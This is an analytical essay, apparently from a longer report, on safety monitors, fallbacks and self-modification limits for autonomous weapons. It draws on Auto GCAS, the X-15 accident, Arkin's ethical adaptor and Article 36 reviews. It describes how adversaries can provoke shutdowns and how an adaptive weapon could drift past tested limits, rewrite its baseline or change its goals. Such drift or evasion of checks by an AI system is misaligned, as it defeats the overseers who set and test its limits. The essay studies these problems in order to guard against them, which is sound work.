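A backup that only levels the wings and pulls up is much easier to check. It does not have to find targets or save fuel, and engineers can list the speeds, heights and angles from which it must work. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), which applies Simplex to drones under cyberattack, describes the safety controller as simple enough to test exhaustively, while the complex controller may be impossible to verify. Engineers also don't have to retest the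 monitor and backup whenever they change the complex controller. If the brigade in the valley installed a new classifier, the tested limits would stay in place.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) go further by not requiring advance proof that the backup is safe. Their system checks each plan from the backup as it arrives. This can work because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, the machine can follow the last safe plan if the backup fails to produce a safe new one. In one of the 2021 paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

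This moves the burden of proof to the monitor, which someone still has to verify. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and report that the usual answer is to keep the switching logic simple. They also advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would be enough, because every added component can fail.

### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor saw this from another aircraft and called on him three times to recover. The instructor had detected the problem but could not fly the unconscious student's jet for him. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000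 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS is the best documented military system of this kind. It compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and continuously predicts the path a recovery would take. It acts when that path, with a safety margin, meets the ground. On the F-16 it always rolls the wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, stopping as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. One early save came during a strafing attack when, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system pulled the pilot out of his dive a split second before impact.

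Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35 version of Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. It then returns control to the pilot. On the F-22, the pilot sets a minimum altitude as an artificial floor.

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or switch the whole system off. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment it depends on has failed.

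The designers took needless activations seriously because one pilot had said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew at the ground from many angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the engineers decided that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. For low flying, pilots can also choose a mode with thinner safety margins, which gives them less protection.

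The Air Force Research Laboratory's latest count, in its undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Its earlier count, which included a save in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives slightly higher figures of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

The number of aircraft the system has saved depends partly on what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three F-22 saves. Lockheed Martin, relying on a Pentagon safety office, accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, from 2016, the software detected the danger and sounded an alert, but the disoriented pilot triggered the correction himself.

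A dozen or so saves is a strong record for a system that acts only in the last moments before a crash, and armed forces are still investing in the idea. Teichmann (2026) writes in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, a US Air Force photo caption from April, that work is under way to expand and upgrade the F-16 version. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for an F-16 system that takes over if the pilot loses consciousness, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

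The record of Auto GCAS, however, is weaker evidence for autonomous weapons than it first appears. Auto GCAS corrects human pilots, whereas a monitor on an autonomous weapon would have to correct a machine. The mathematics is the same, but when Auto GCAS has bad data it does nothing, which is usually safe because a pilot is flying the aircraft. If the monitor on an uncrewed munition fails, nobody is on board to take over.

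### When the link is lost

Losing contact with the operator is one of the easiest faults for a machine to detect. The control station sends a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and the weapon starts a timer whenever the signal stops. This requires no target recognition or understanding of the battle. The idea that a weapon should become harmless once its user loses control of it is much older than autonomous weapons. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark.

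The harder choice is what the weapon should do next.

| Response to a lost link | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | Reusable drones that can navigate without the link | The enemy may be jamming satellite navigation too, or the drone may bring a live warhead back over friendly troops |
| Circle and wait, with attacks blocked | Short interruptions | The drone burns fuel and is exposed to enemy fire |
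| Disarm and crash | Cheap munitions near empty ground | People may have moved there since the planners drew the map |
| Self-destruct in the air | Weapons that the enemy must not capture | Fragments fall on whoever is below |
| Continue the attack | A fixed target that a person chose before launch | Nobody can correct an error that appears after launch |

These responses can follow one another. Each munition over the valley could block its own attacks after five seconds without a signal, circle for ten minutes in case the link returns, and then disarm and crash. The first delay matters most because a munition flying at 40 metres per second covers 200 metres in five seconds, which may be its entire dive. But too short a delay would interrupt attacks whenever a hill briefly blocked the signal.

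A stop of this kind does not make every weapon acceptable. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives an example in his *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

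Work connects this to a Pentagon rule that a weapon which cannot finish its attack within the time its commander intended must either end it or ask an operator before continuing. Asking requires a data link, which adds cost and gives the enemy something to attack. A timer is enough to end the mission, but it would not have prevented a mistaken attack in the first few minutes.

### When stopping is dangerous

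The first objection is that stopping a system can get people killed. For example, a monitor might shut down an air-defence battery that protects a town against rockets because the battery is firing unusually fast. The software may be shooting at birds, but the enemy may instead have launched its largest attack of the war. If the monitor is wrong, the town loses its protection when it most needs it.

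Even in peacetime, the safe action varies with the machine. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup system has to make it circle. Correcting one danger can also create another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If the system avoids the ground first, the aircraft may cross the boundary. An armed drone near a frontier might then enter a neutral country's airspace.

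Supporters reply that the backup does not have to switch off the whole system. Work notes that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which can fire automatically under human supervision, can revert quickly to human control. The battery could therefore require its crew to approve each shot. Or it could hold fire only on the object in doubt, such as one transmitting a civil aircraft's code, and keep shooting at the rest. Hobbs and colleagues also describe backups that continue the task with a simpler, verified controller, though with poorer performance.

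This answers the objection to a total shutdown, but the handover is difficult. A crew that has to start approving every shot during a rocket attack may be little better off than one with no battery. Designers of weapons that protect people therefore have to test how the fallback performs under attack, as well as checking that the monitor switches to it. The problem is much smaller for an attacking munition over a valley, because holding fire rarely puts anyone nearby in immediate danger.

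### Provoked shutdowns

An enemy who knows the limits can try to trigger them, most obviously by jamming the link. If the munitions also break off when their camera and heat sensor disagree, the enemy can cause a disagreement by covering its launchers with insulating sheets. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance can enlarge the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach.

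But a monitor can also defend against attacks. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* describes a drone with a switch that handles an attack on the complex controller like any other fault. When the drone leaves its safe limits, the simple controller takes over and brings it back under control.

Designers can make it less useful for an enemy to trigger automatic stops by choosing what the weapon does when it is jammed. A short burst of jamming is enough if it makes the munitions crash at once, but if they circle for ten minutes instead, the enemy has to keep jamming, which may reveal where the jammer is. Some loss remains in either case, and an armed force that expects heavy jamming may decide that the weapon is not worth buying. Forbidding automatic stops would not help much, since the same jammer would also block the operator's abort command.

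### Writing a limit against unlawful attack

The most serious objection is that an unlawful attack is harder to specify than the crashes Auto GCAS prevents. Auto GCAS has an unusually easy task because the ground is where the map shows it, instruments measure the aircraft's height and speed, and no pilot wants to hit the ground. A rule against unlawful attack would need to cover whether the people in a truck are soldiers, whether they are surrendering and whether a strike would be proportionate, none of which a sensor measures directly. Hobbs and colleagues quote a judgement that writing down what an autonomous system must do is "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying it.

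A monitor also needs evidence that does not come from the weapon's own classifier. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate computers alone leave a system open to shared and design-level faults, which are common in components that learn. The usual remedy is to use a different kind of sensor or algorithm for the check. The paper extends Simplex from control to perception, so the simple component checks what the complex one recognises as well as how it steers. However, a simple, verifiable method for recognising obstacles does not provide a comparable method for recognising civilians.

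Supporters can reply that the monitor does not have to judge lawfulness, because people can set limits that a machine can measure, such as the edge of the permitted area, the latest time for an attack, or a minimum distance from every known school. In the valley, a munition diving at a tractor inside the permitted area would meet all of these limits. A different limit might help after the first strike, though it would not save the first farmer. If the monitors blocked further attacks until the operator had looked at the result, the other eleven munitions would circle while she discovered the burning tractor.

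The comparison with Auto GCAS is therefore fair for limits on place, time and number, but poor for limits on who may be attacked. A commander who buys a weapon with a run-time monitor should ask for a list of the limits the monitor enforces, because a general assurance that the weapon will stop when it goes wrong would be misleading.

### The decision and the record

A system that stops itself acts before people can review the decision. Auto GCAS acts at the last moment, which leaves no time for the pilot to approve the maneuver, though the pilot can interrupt it. A munition that breaks off its dive may end an attack that its operator had good reason to want. The operator could have an override too, but she may have only a blurred picture from the camera that caused the problem, while a pilot can look out at the ground. Letting her order a second attack would be safer than letting her cancel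 an abort mid-dive.

People may also rely too much on the safeguard. A test pilot named Hamilton, quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, warned that pilots cannot use Auto GCAS "as a crutch". A planner who trusts a monitor to keep munitions out of a village may take less care over where to send them.

A successful automatic stop can also hide the fault that made it necessary. If a monitor corrects a classifier several times a day and nobody counts the corrections, the classifier looks reliable. The requirements for Auto GCAS deal with this by making the system notify the pilot whenever a recovery starts or ends, and record data about each one. Even so, Lockheed Martin told Popular Science that it had too little data from the on-board software to carry out its usual analysis of the three F-22 incidents, although the aircraft came home and investigators could interview the pilots.

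A munition that disarms itself and crashes may destroy its log, and jamming can stop it from sending a report before it crashes. Some proposals would require commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected, and would require an investigation of every unintended attack on civilians. But an attack that a monitor prevents leaves no victims and perhaps no evidence. If all twelve munitions aborted attacks on tractors and crashed while the enemy was jamming the valley, the brigade might blame the jamming and load the same classifier into the next twelve.

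## The view that a system may modify itself within limits set in advance

An automatic stop leaves the underlying fault in place. Even if monitors call off every dive at a tractor in the snowy valley, the classifier will keep labelling tractors as rocket launchers. Supporters of bounded self-modification would let the weapon detect such a fault, trigger the correction and carry it out during use. People would be involved only beforehand, when they set and test limits on how far the weapon may change. Whether this is safe depends on what the weapon may change and whether the limits hold.

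### Four depths of self-modification

A system can modify its parameters, its learned models, its code or its goals.

| What changes | Example in a loitering munition | Can people test the limit beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter, which is a single setting | The munition raises the certainty it needs before an attack from 80 to 85 per cent | Usually, by trying many settings across the range |
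| A learned model, whose behaviour depends on very many numbers set by training | The classifier retrains itself on images of snow from the current flight | Only in part, because the numbers change together |
| Code | The software writes itself a new routine for comparing the camera with the heat sensor | Hardly, unless someone tests the new code before it runs |
| Goals | The munition finds no launchers and starts to hunt supply trucks | No |

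The view best fits changes to a system's parameters, which its supporters accept. Changes to a learned model are a borderline case. In-field learning, which the Defense Innovation Board called online learning, can produce versions that nobody has tried, so supporters can accept it only with a further check on how each new version behaves. Rewritten code falls outside the view unless someone tests it first, as with machine-written patches that wait for approval. Changes to goals always fall outside it, because a change counts as a correction only if it serves some aim, and a weapon that could replace its aim could make any behaviour count as correct.

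The line between goals and means is not always sharp. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen writes that AI can form subgoals but not the top-level goal. A munition looking for launchers might begin to follow supply trucks because trucks lead to launchers. Following the trucks is a change of method, but if the munition then attacks a truck to force the launcher into the open, its operators will reasonably say that it has changed its goal.

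Schraagen also discusses a definition by Taddeo and Blanchard, in which an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states and perhaps its "transition rules", which govern how it moves from one state to the next. He takes this to describe a learning system. But a ship's gun that updates its estimate of a missile's path is also changing an internal state, and few people would call that self-modification. To count as self-modification, the change has to affect how the weapon treats later targets as well.

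### Why an unchanged system can become unsafe

Tests show how a system behaves under test conditions, and conditions can change even if the software is frozen. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagines a ground vehicle whose sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. The enemy may have put out decoy wheels cut from cardboard, or fog may be making the sensor mistake every vehicle for a truck. The confidence figure describes how well the image fits what the model learned, so it can stay at 95 per cent even when the identification is wrong. Schraagen makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which companies have tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona and which have trouble with broken traffic lights and crossing cyclists.

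Supporters add that war changes faster than armed forces can approve new software. If an enemy changes its decoys every week, and testing and approving a new classifier takes three months, the decoys will have changed about a dozen times before soldiers receive it. Devitt writes that planning and action in war are speeding up and that people and machines alike must adapt to changing circumstances, though she does not argue for self-modifying weapons. She cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Neither she nor Schraagen measures how quickly a fielded classifier goes out of date, so this part of the case is plausible but unproven.

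Even if something must change, it does not follow that the weapon should make the change. Engineers could retrain the classifier and send out a new version. Self-modification has a clear advantage only when there is no communications link for sending the update, or no time to prepare and send it.

The conditions that make a frozen system outdated also make it hard for a weapon to learn well. Schraagen quotes another researcher, Lindsay, who argues that AI relies on plentiful data and stable collective judgements, and that war makes both scarce. A munition over the valley will detect few launchers in the snow, and nobody will confirm which of its labels were right. The enemy also controls much of what the munition detects. A decoy that fools a frozen classifier may make the attacker waste one munition, but if the classifier learns from the decoy, later attacks can fail too.

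### Change in one direction only

One way to contain these risks is to let a weapon become more restrained during a mission but never less. The roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam of Georgia Tech proposed such a limit in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). Their work was part of a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. Arkin wrote in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) that the project aimed to create an artificial "conscience" for armed robots. The software stayed a prototype, and Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use it.

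*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a separate component, called the ethical governor, that checks the plan before an attack against stored prohibitions and estimates the harm to civilians. Afterwards, the adaptor compares that estimate with the damage that the robot, troops on the ground or other sources report. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set amount, the adaptor adds points to a running total called guilt, though the designers do not claim that the robot feels anything.

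With the weights from their test, one attack adds

*a* × (∞ × *F* + 1 × *N* + 50 × *E* + 25 × *S*)

Here *F* is the number of friendly casualties and *N* the number of civilian casualties. *E* measures the civilian casualties, and *S* the damage to buildings, beyond what the target's military importance allowed. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Because friendly casualties have infinite weight, a single one brings guilt to its maximum. The full formula also includes a starting threshold for each robot and a term for operators' input, but neither appears in the worked example.

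Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When the guilt total passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission. At a maximum, 100 in the test, it switches off every weapon, though the robot can still scout. The total cannot fall during the mission, and the weapons stay off until people have reviewed what happened. Operators may override the adaptor if they explicitly take responsibility and submit to an external review.

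In the simulated test, an uncrewed helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians, but two civilians die and a nearby building suffers heavy damage. The mission is of medium importance, so the adaptor adds

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This removes the bombs from use. The helicopter then attacks the next target with its Hellfire missiles, causes more unpredicted civilian casualties and reaches the maximum. Arkin and colleagues do not give thresholds for the individual weapon classes, but the threshold must be below 57.75 for the bombs and at least 57.75 for the missiles.

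They describe all these numbers as arbitrary placeholders, and small choices among them have large effects. The calculation counts the two deaths as a single step of underestimate, although the written definition of *E* refers to the number of casualties above the allowance. If the allowance was zero, counting both deaths would have added 95.25 points, close to full disarmament after one attack. In a high-importance mission, by contrast, the importance factor reduces the points added for the same mistake to 38.5, so the helicopter would reach the maximum at the third such mistake instead of the second.

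The adaptor's main weakness is that it cannot react to harm that nobody recognises. In the test, ground forces found the two dead civilians, while the helicopter itself detected only the damaged building. Without the ground forces, the attack would have added 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 points, and the helicopter could have repeated it five times before losing all its weapons.

The munitions over the valley would do worse, because a munition that hits a tractor destroys itself and another would have to assess the result. If the second munition carries the same classifier, it will mistake the burning tractor for a launcher and record no civilian damage, so the total will stay at zero. The adaptor therefore offers little protection when a weapon mistakes a farmer for an enemy, though it suits one that identifies its target correctly but underestimates the blast.

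Removing weapons does not always reduce the danger. The adaptor ranks them by destructive power, but one guided bomb may endanger fewer bystanders than a long burst from a chain gun. Arkin and colleagues claim only that a robot that can stop using weapons after causing unexpected harm is better than one that cannot. That claim is fair as long as commanders do not expect the robot to detect every mistake.

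### A fixed range and the X-15 accident

Aircraft engineers have long used settings that move both up and down within a range. An adaptive flight control system adjusts its own gain, which is how strongly it moves the controls in response to an error. High gain is useful in thin air, where control surfaces have little effect, but in denser air it can make the aircraft overcorrect.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the nose is off course by an angle *e*. The controller orders a correction of *k* × *e*, where *k* is the gain, and the air makes a share *b* of that correction effective. The error that remains is

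*e* × (1 − *kb*)

With a gain of 10 and *b* at 0.1 in thin air, the error disappears in one step. If the aircraft then descends until *b* is 0.3, the same gain turns an error of 1 degree into −2 degrees, then 4, then −8. The correction works only while the gain times *b* stays between 0 and 2. A permitted range of 1 to 10 would therefore include a gain that is ideal at high altitude but dangerous lower down.

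The best-known accident with such a system happened on 15 November 1967 to the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, only one aircraft in the programme, the X-15-3, had adaptive flight control. The pilot was Major Michael Adams. NASA's timeline of the flight shows how quickly he lost control:

- **10:33:25.** The flight controller on the ground told Adams that he was a little high but in good shape.
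- **10:33:39.** Adams reported that the controls seemed "squirrelly".
- **10:34:01.** He said that he was in a spin.
- **10:34:30.** After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down in a 45-degree dive.
- **10:34:37.** The adaptive system entered a limit cycle, an oscillation that a control system keeps going by itself.

In principle Adams could still have rolled upright, pulled out and landed. But the gain was too high, and the aircraft pitched up and down with growing force until it broke up. The accelerations incapacitated Adams, and he died.

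The adaptive system went into its limit cycle only after the spin, so it does not by itself explain why Adams lost control, but it took away his chance of recovery. The aircraft also had a fixed-gain mode, and in December 1961 its pilot had switched one channel to it after a milder limit cycle. Adams had only seven seconds between leaving the spin and the start of the limit cycle. Observers on the ground did not warn him either, and the controller had reassured him 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

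NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the accident as the only one in aerospace flight to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident is little evidence of how often such systems fail, but it shows that a setting can suit one part of a flight and destroy the aircraft in another. A single range of allowed settings for the whole mission is therefore a poor limit.

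Later work varied the limit with flight conditions. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the circumstances of the accident in detail and designed a controller that they could prove correct. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* explains that the design uses gain scheduling, in which engineers set the gain in advance for different flight conditions. The design also allows for control surfaces that have already moved as far as they can. In the simplified calculation, scheduling would cap the gain at 2/*b*, which is 20 in the thin air and about 6.7 in the denser air.

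Such a proof depends on equations for how an aircraft moves. Engineers have no comparable equations for how snow changes a tractor's appearance, so they cannot calculate a safe range for a targeting threshold in the same way.

### Permission written beforehand

When a weapon system will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for an operator to supervise, people can still write down beforehand what it may do and under which conditions. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive" for this purpose. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they refuse in case they later cannot decide for themselves.

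A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run the mission in simulation, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that take too long. They would then specify what the system may do and what triggers each action. The directive would describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it needs, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function and which records the system must keep.

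Devitt's directive authorises a set of actions, and the system cannot depart from it or modify itself. People use what they learn from one operation to plan the next. A supporter of self-modification would have to add rules to the directive on which settings may change, how far, on what evidence and when the system must return to its tested version. In the valley, the directive might then allow a munition to raise the certainty it needs from 80 to at most 95 per cent when snow covers more than half the image. It would also have to state what happens if the snow melts.

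Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. She cites considerable evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that a machine can be restricted to functions that people can plan for. But the comparison has another weakness, because relatives and doctors can interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, while a munition without a communications link has nobody to interpret its instructions. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy ethical and legal concerns.

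Schraagen gives a more general account of advance permission. He bases his idea of bounded autonomy on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason about simplified models of the world because the world is too complex. In the same way, a weapon acts autonomously only within a simplified model and under constraints that people imposed. Schraagen distinguishes "mission autonomy", which covers what the system should do and under what constraints, from "platform autonomy", the machine's freedom to carry out the task. Mission autonomy belongs to people, often hundreds of them across planning, design and testing.

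Schraagen rejects weapons that learn without outside intervention, because commanders could neither predict nor trust them, although this approach might seem to suit bounded self-modification. He has good reason to treat limits on action differently from limits on change. A map will show whether a munition has left its permitted area, but if the munition has changed how it recognises a launcher, each attack may still appear to fall within its orders. He also expects testing to reveal any mismatch between the constraints and the weapon's behaviour, and the tests provide less assurance if the weapon changes afterwards.

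### How small changes add up

Even a strict limit on each change can fail when changes accumulate. Suppose that a munition may attack only if its camera and heat sensor place the object within 10 metres of each other. Snow makes the heat readings less precise, so the software may loosen this threshold by up to 2 per cent at each update. Every update starts from the result of the previous one, and after *n* updates the threshold can reach

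10 × 1.02ⁿ metres

If each update can raise a setting by 2 per cent, ten updates can move it from the 10 metres that engineers tested to 12.19 metres, about 22 per cent higher. After 35 updates it can almost double. A check that compares each version only with the previous one will approve every update.

The limit must therefore apply to the difference from the tested baseline. If the threshold may never differ from its original 10 metres by more than 2 per cent, it stays between 9.8 and 10.2 metres however many updates follow. A run-time monitor could enforce this, as long as the software that makes the updates cannot alter the baseline or the rule.

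The drawback of these limits is that adaptation soon stops. If snow requires a threshold of 12 metres, the munition will reach 10.2 and have to hold its fire or request help, and engineers will have to test a wider range. If technicians take the tempting shortcut of adopting the latest version as the new baseline after each mission without repeating the tests, the threshold starts to drift again, by 2 per cent a mission instead of 2 per cent an update.

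Distance from the baseline is harder to define for a learned model, because the size of a change to its parameters may be a poor guide to how its decisions will change. Engineers could measure the decisions instead. They might store 1,000 test images on board and reject any update that changes the label on more than ten of them, or on any image of an ambulance. But if none of the images shows a tractor in snow, an update could pass this check and still lead to attacks on farmers. The stored images are least likely to cover unfamiliar conditions, which are the ones that require the system to learn.

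### Approving a range of systems

An operator can learn how a munition tends to fail if its software doesn't change. If it confuses launchers with tractors at dusk, she can watch for that. When the munition is allowed to modify itself, the approval she relies on covers every version within the limits, and her experience comes from versions that may no longer exist.

A system that may adjust ten settings, each with three permitted values, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. Engineers can test many of them in simulation but only a few in flight. Two changes that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. For example, lowering the certainty requirement might do no harm while the two sensors must agree closely, and loosening the agreement requirement might do no harm while the certainty requirement is high. With both relaxed, the munition could attack a tractor that either check,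 if kept strict, would have ruled out as a target. Lawyers who review a weapon that learns face the same rapid growth in combinations.

Devitt argues that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information cannot take full moral responsibility for a directive. By that standard, a commander who approves a range of modifications needs to know how the worst version within it performs, as well as the average, because the worst version may be the one operating over a village.

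Records would help to some extent. Each munition could report every change while its link lasts, and the operator could order it back to the tested version. But she cannot work out which objects a munition will now attack from a report that its sensor threshold has moved from 10 to 10.2 metres. For a retrained classifier, even the engineers may not know without running new tests. After an hour over the valley, the twelve munitions may have scanned different roads, fields and patches of snow, and adjusted themselves differently. If one breaks off its dive and another attacks, the operator cannot tell from their behaviour whether they found different objects or now judge the same objects differently.

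## The view that no system should change after it is fielded

Supporters of this view accept that armed forces will update their software, but they want people to make every change away from the battlefield, test it and submit it to a new legal review. Between reviews, the weapon in use stays identical to the one the reviewers approved.

The argument begins with the legal rule that an armed force may use a weapon only if it can foresee the effects well enough to judge whether an attack will be lawful. It gains that foresight by reviewing and testing a particular version. If the weapon then learns in the field, the review and test results no longer apply to it. On this view, people must therefore make any changes away from the field, and lawyers must review the changed weapon before anyone uses it.

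The demand for foresight has wide support. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a provisional draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, would prohibit using such weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) finds the same idea in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court considered these weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war because nobody can contain their destructive force in space or time.

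A test covers only the version tested. Suppose a classifier mislabels one tractor in a hundred. Its chance of labelling 300 tractor images correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Technicians who see no mistakes in 300 images can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, at least in conditions like those in the images. If the classifier then retrains itself in flight, the new version may be better or worse, but the technicians have no test results for it.

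### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can therefore clear a weapon for use on the open sea but not in a city. The treaty does not set out a review procedure, and only a few states are known to carry out reviews. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it had a review process before the protocol existed.

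Reviewers traditionally examine the weapon itself, for example whether it causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature. They leave the commander to judge whether each attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the commander's work, so its reviewers must also ask whether it identifies lawful targets well enough. The law sets no clear standard for this. An international tribunal has referred to reasonable belief, some states' rules of engagement require reasonable certainty, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine should match a trained soldier or do better.

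Countries that review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally. The GGE on LAWS draft similarly calls for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also has rules on retesting.

| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
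| A battery of the same weight and endurance | No | Neither the targets nor the effects change |
| A battery that triples the flight time | Probably | The munition can search a larger area, and more can change after launch |
| A larger warhead | Yes | Each strike endangers more bystanders |
| Last week's new classifier | Yes | The munition may attack different objects |
| A classifier that retrains itself in flight | Yes | Reviewers must assess versions that do not exist yet |

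The brigade therefore needed a review of last week's classifier, even though people installed it and it has not changed since. The review would have prevented the attacks on tractors only if somebody had tested the classifier in snow.

### Reviewing a weapon that learns in place

To approve in-field learning before deployment, reviewers would have to anticipate what the weapon might encounter, what it would learn from each experience and whether its new behaviour would be lawful. This is probably impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems, because an intelligent enemy will create situations they did not foresee. Reviewers also need to know why the weapon acts as it does, and even the designers of the most capable learning algorithms often cannot explain a particular decision.

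Some of what a weapon learns raises no legal question. For example, a gun that fires at moving vehicles may learn to aim slightly ahead of them, which doesn't change its goal and may not increase the danger to civilians. But if the gun learns that it hits more often when vehicles slow down beside a market, it will begin to fire closer to civilians than its reviewers assumed. It then needs a new review, even if the change to the software is tiny.

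Many lawyers now favour repeated reviews after deployment. The difficulty is that Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use. If a weapon learns to attack ambulances on Tuesday and reviewers discover this on Friday, the review comes too late for anyone it attacked on Wednesday. Each review must therefore also look ahead. Let *B* be the weapon's present behaviours, *R* those it could reasonably learn before the next review, and *L* the lawful ones. Repeated review satisfies Article 36 only if

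*B* ∪ *R* ⊆ *L*

Everything the weapon does now, or might learn to do before the next review, must be lawful. Designers can meet this condition by limiting how much the weapon learns, and armed forces can help by reviewing it more often. If a review is late, the weapon has to stop learning. A freeze is the simplest case, because the weapon then can't learn anything new between reviews.

Repeated review works much better for a ship's gun, which reviewers can examine in port, than for a loitering munition, which flies once and explodes. The munition is reviewed only once, so that review has to cover everything it could learn in flight. Each weapon also learns from its own experience, so each needs its own review. If an army has 200 learning ground robots and a weekly review takes half a day for each, it needs 20 full-time reviewers near the front. The robots could flag changes that call for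 a review, but somebody would have to make sure that they flag the legally important ones.

So repeated reviews justify learning only within limits that people can assess beforehand, which is close to what supporters of bounded self-modification propose.

### Hua on control and predictability

Hua, a lawyer affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains why learning undermines supervision as well as review. An operator who knows the if-then rules of a simple weapon may notice when it is about to depart from them. A learning weapon's behaviour is hard to predict and hard to explain afterwards, so the operator may have an abort button without knowing when to press it. The law has relied on human control to keep a weapon's effects predictable, but a person at the controls of a learning weapon can still be unable to predict its effects.

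A supporter of the freeze could use all of this, but Hua argues that future learning weapons might spare more civilians without human supervision than with it. She adopts a standard from another lawyer, Alan Schuller, under which a weapon is acceptable if people can reasonably predict that it will comply with the law. She also adds a duty to program the weapon for the best feasible compliance. She would concentrate human control in design, testing and verification. Testers would try the weapon with different operators as well as in different terrain, because some operators trust a machine too much and others override sound decisions that surprise them.

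In her example, a weapon plans a strike that will kill ten civilians, and a supervisor overrides it and chooses a target that looks more lawful. She writes that the strike on the second target kills fewer than ten, but her argument works only if it kills more. Even with that correction, the example assumes that the weapon's estimate is right, which the supervisor cannot know.

Hua's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and far surpassed human players. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a weapon may never receive confirmation of whom it killed. The example also gives little support for learning in the field, because AlphaGo Zero learned in training. An armed force could train a weapon the same way, then freeze and test it before use. Hua's case against compulsory supervision may still be right for a frozen weapon. For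 a weapon that goes on learning, her own standard requires a prediction that current testing methods can rarely support.

### The Red Cross on unpredictable weapons

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a weapon "predictable". Reliability is how consistently the weapon works without failing. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowledge of how the weapon carries out its task, and in the broad sense it is knowledge of what will happen when somebody uses the weapon in a particular place.

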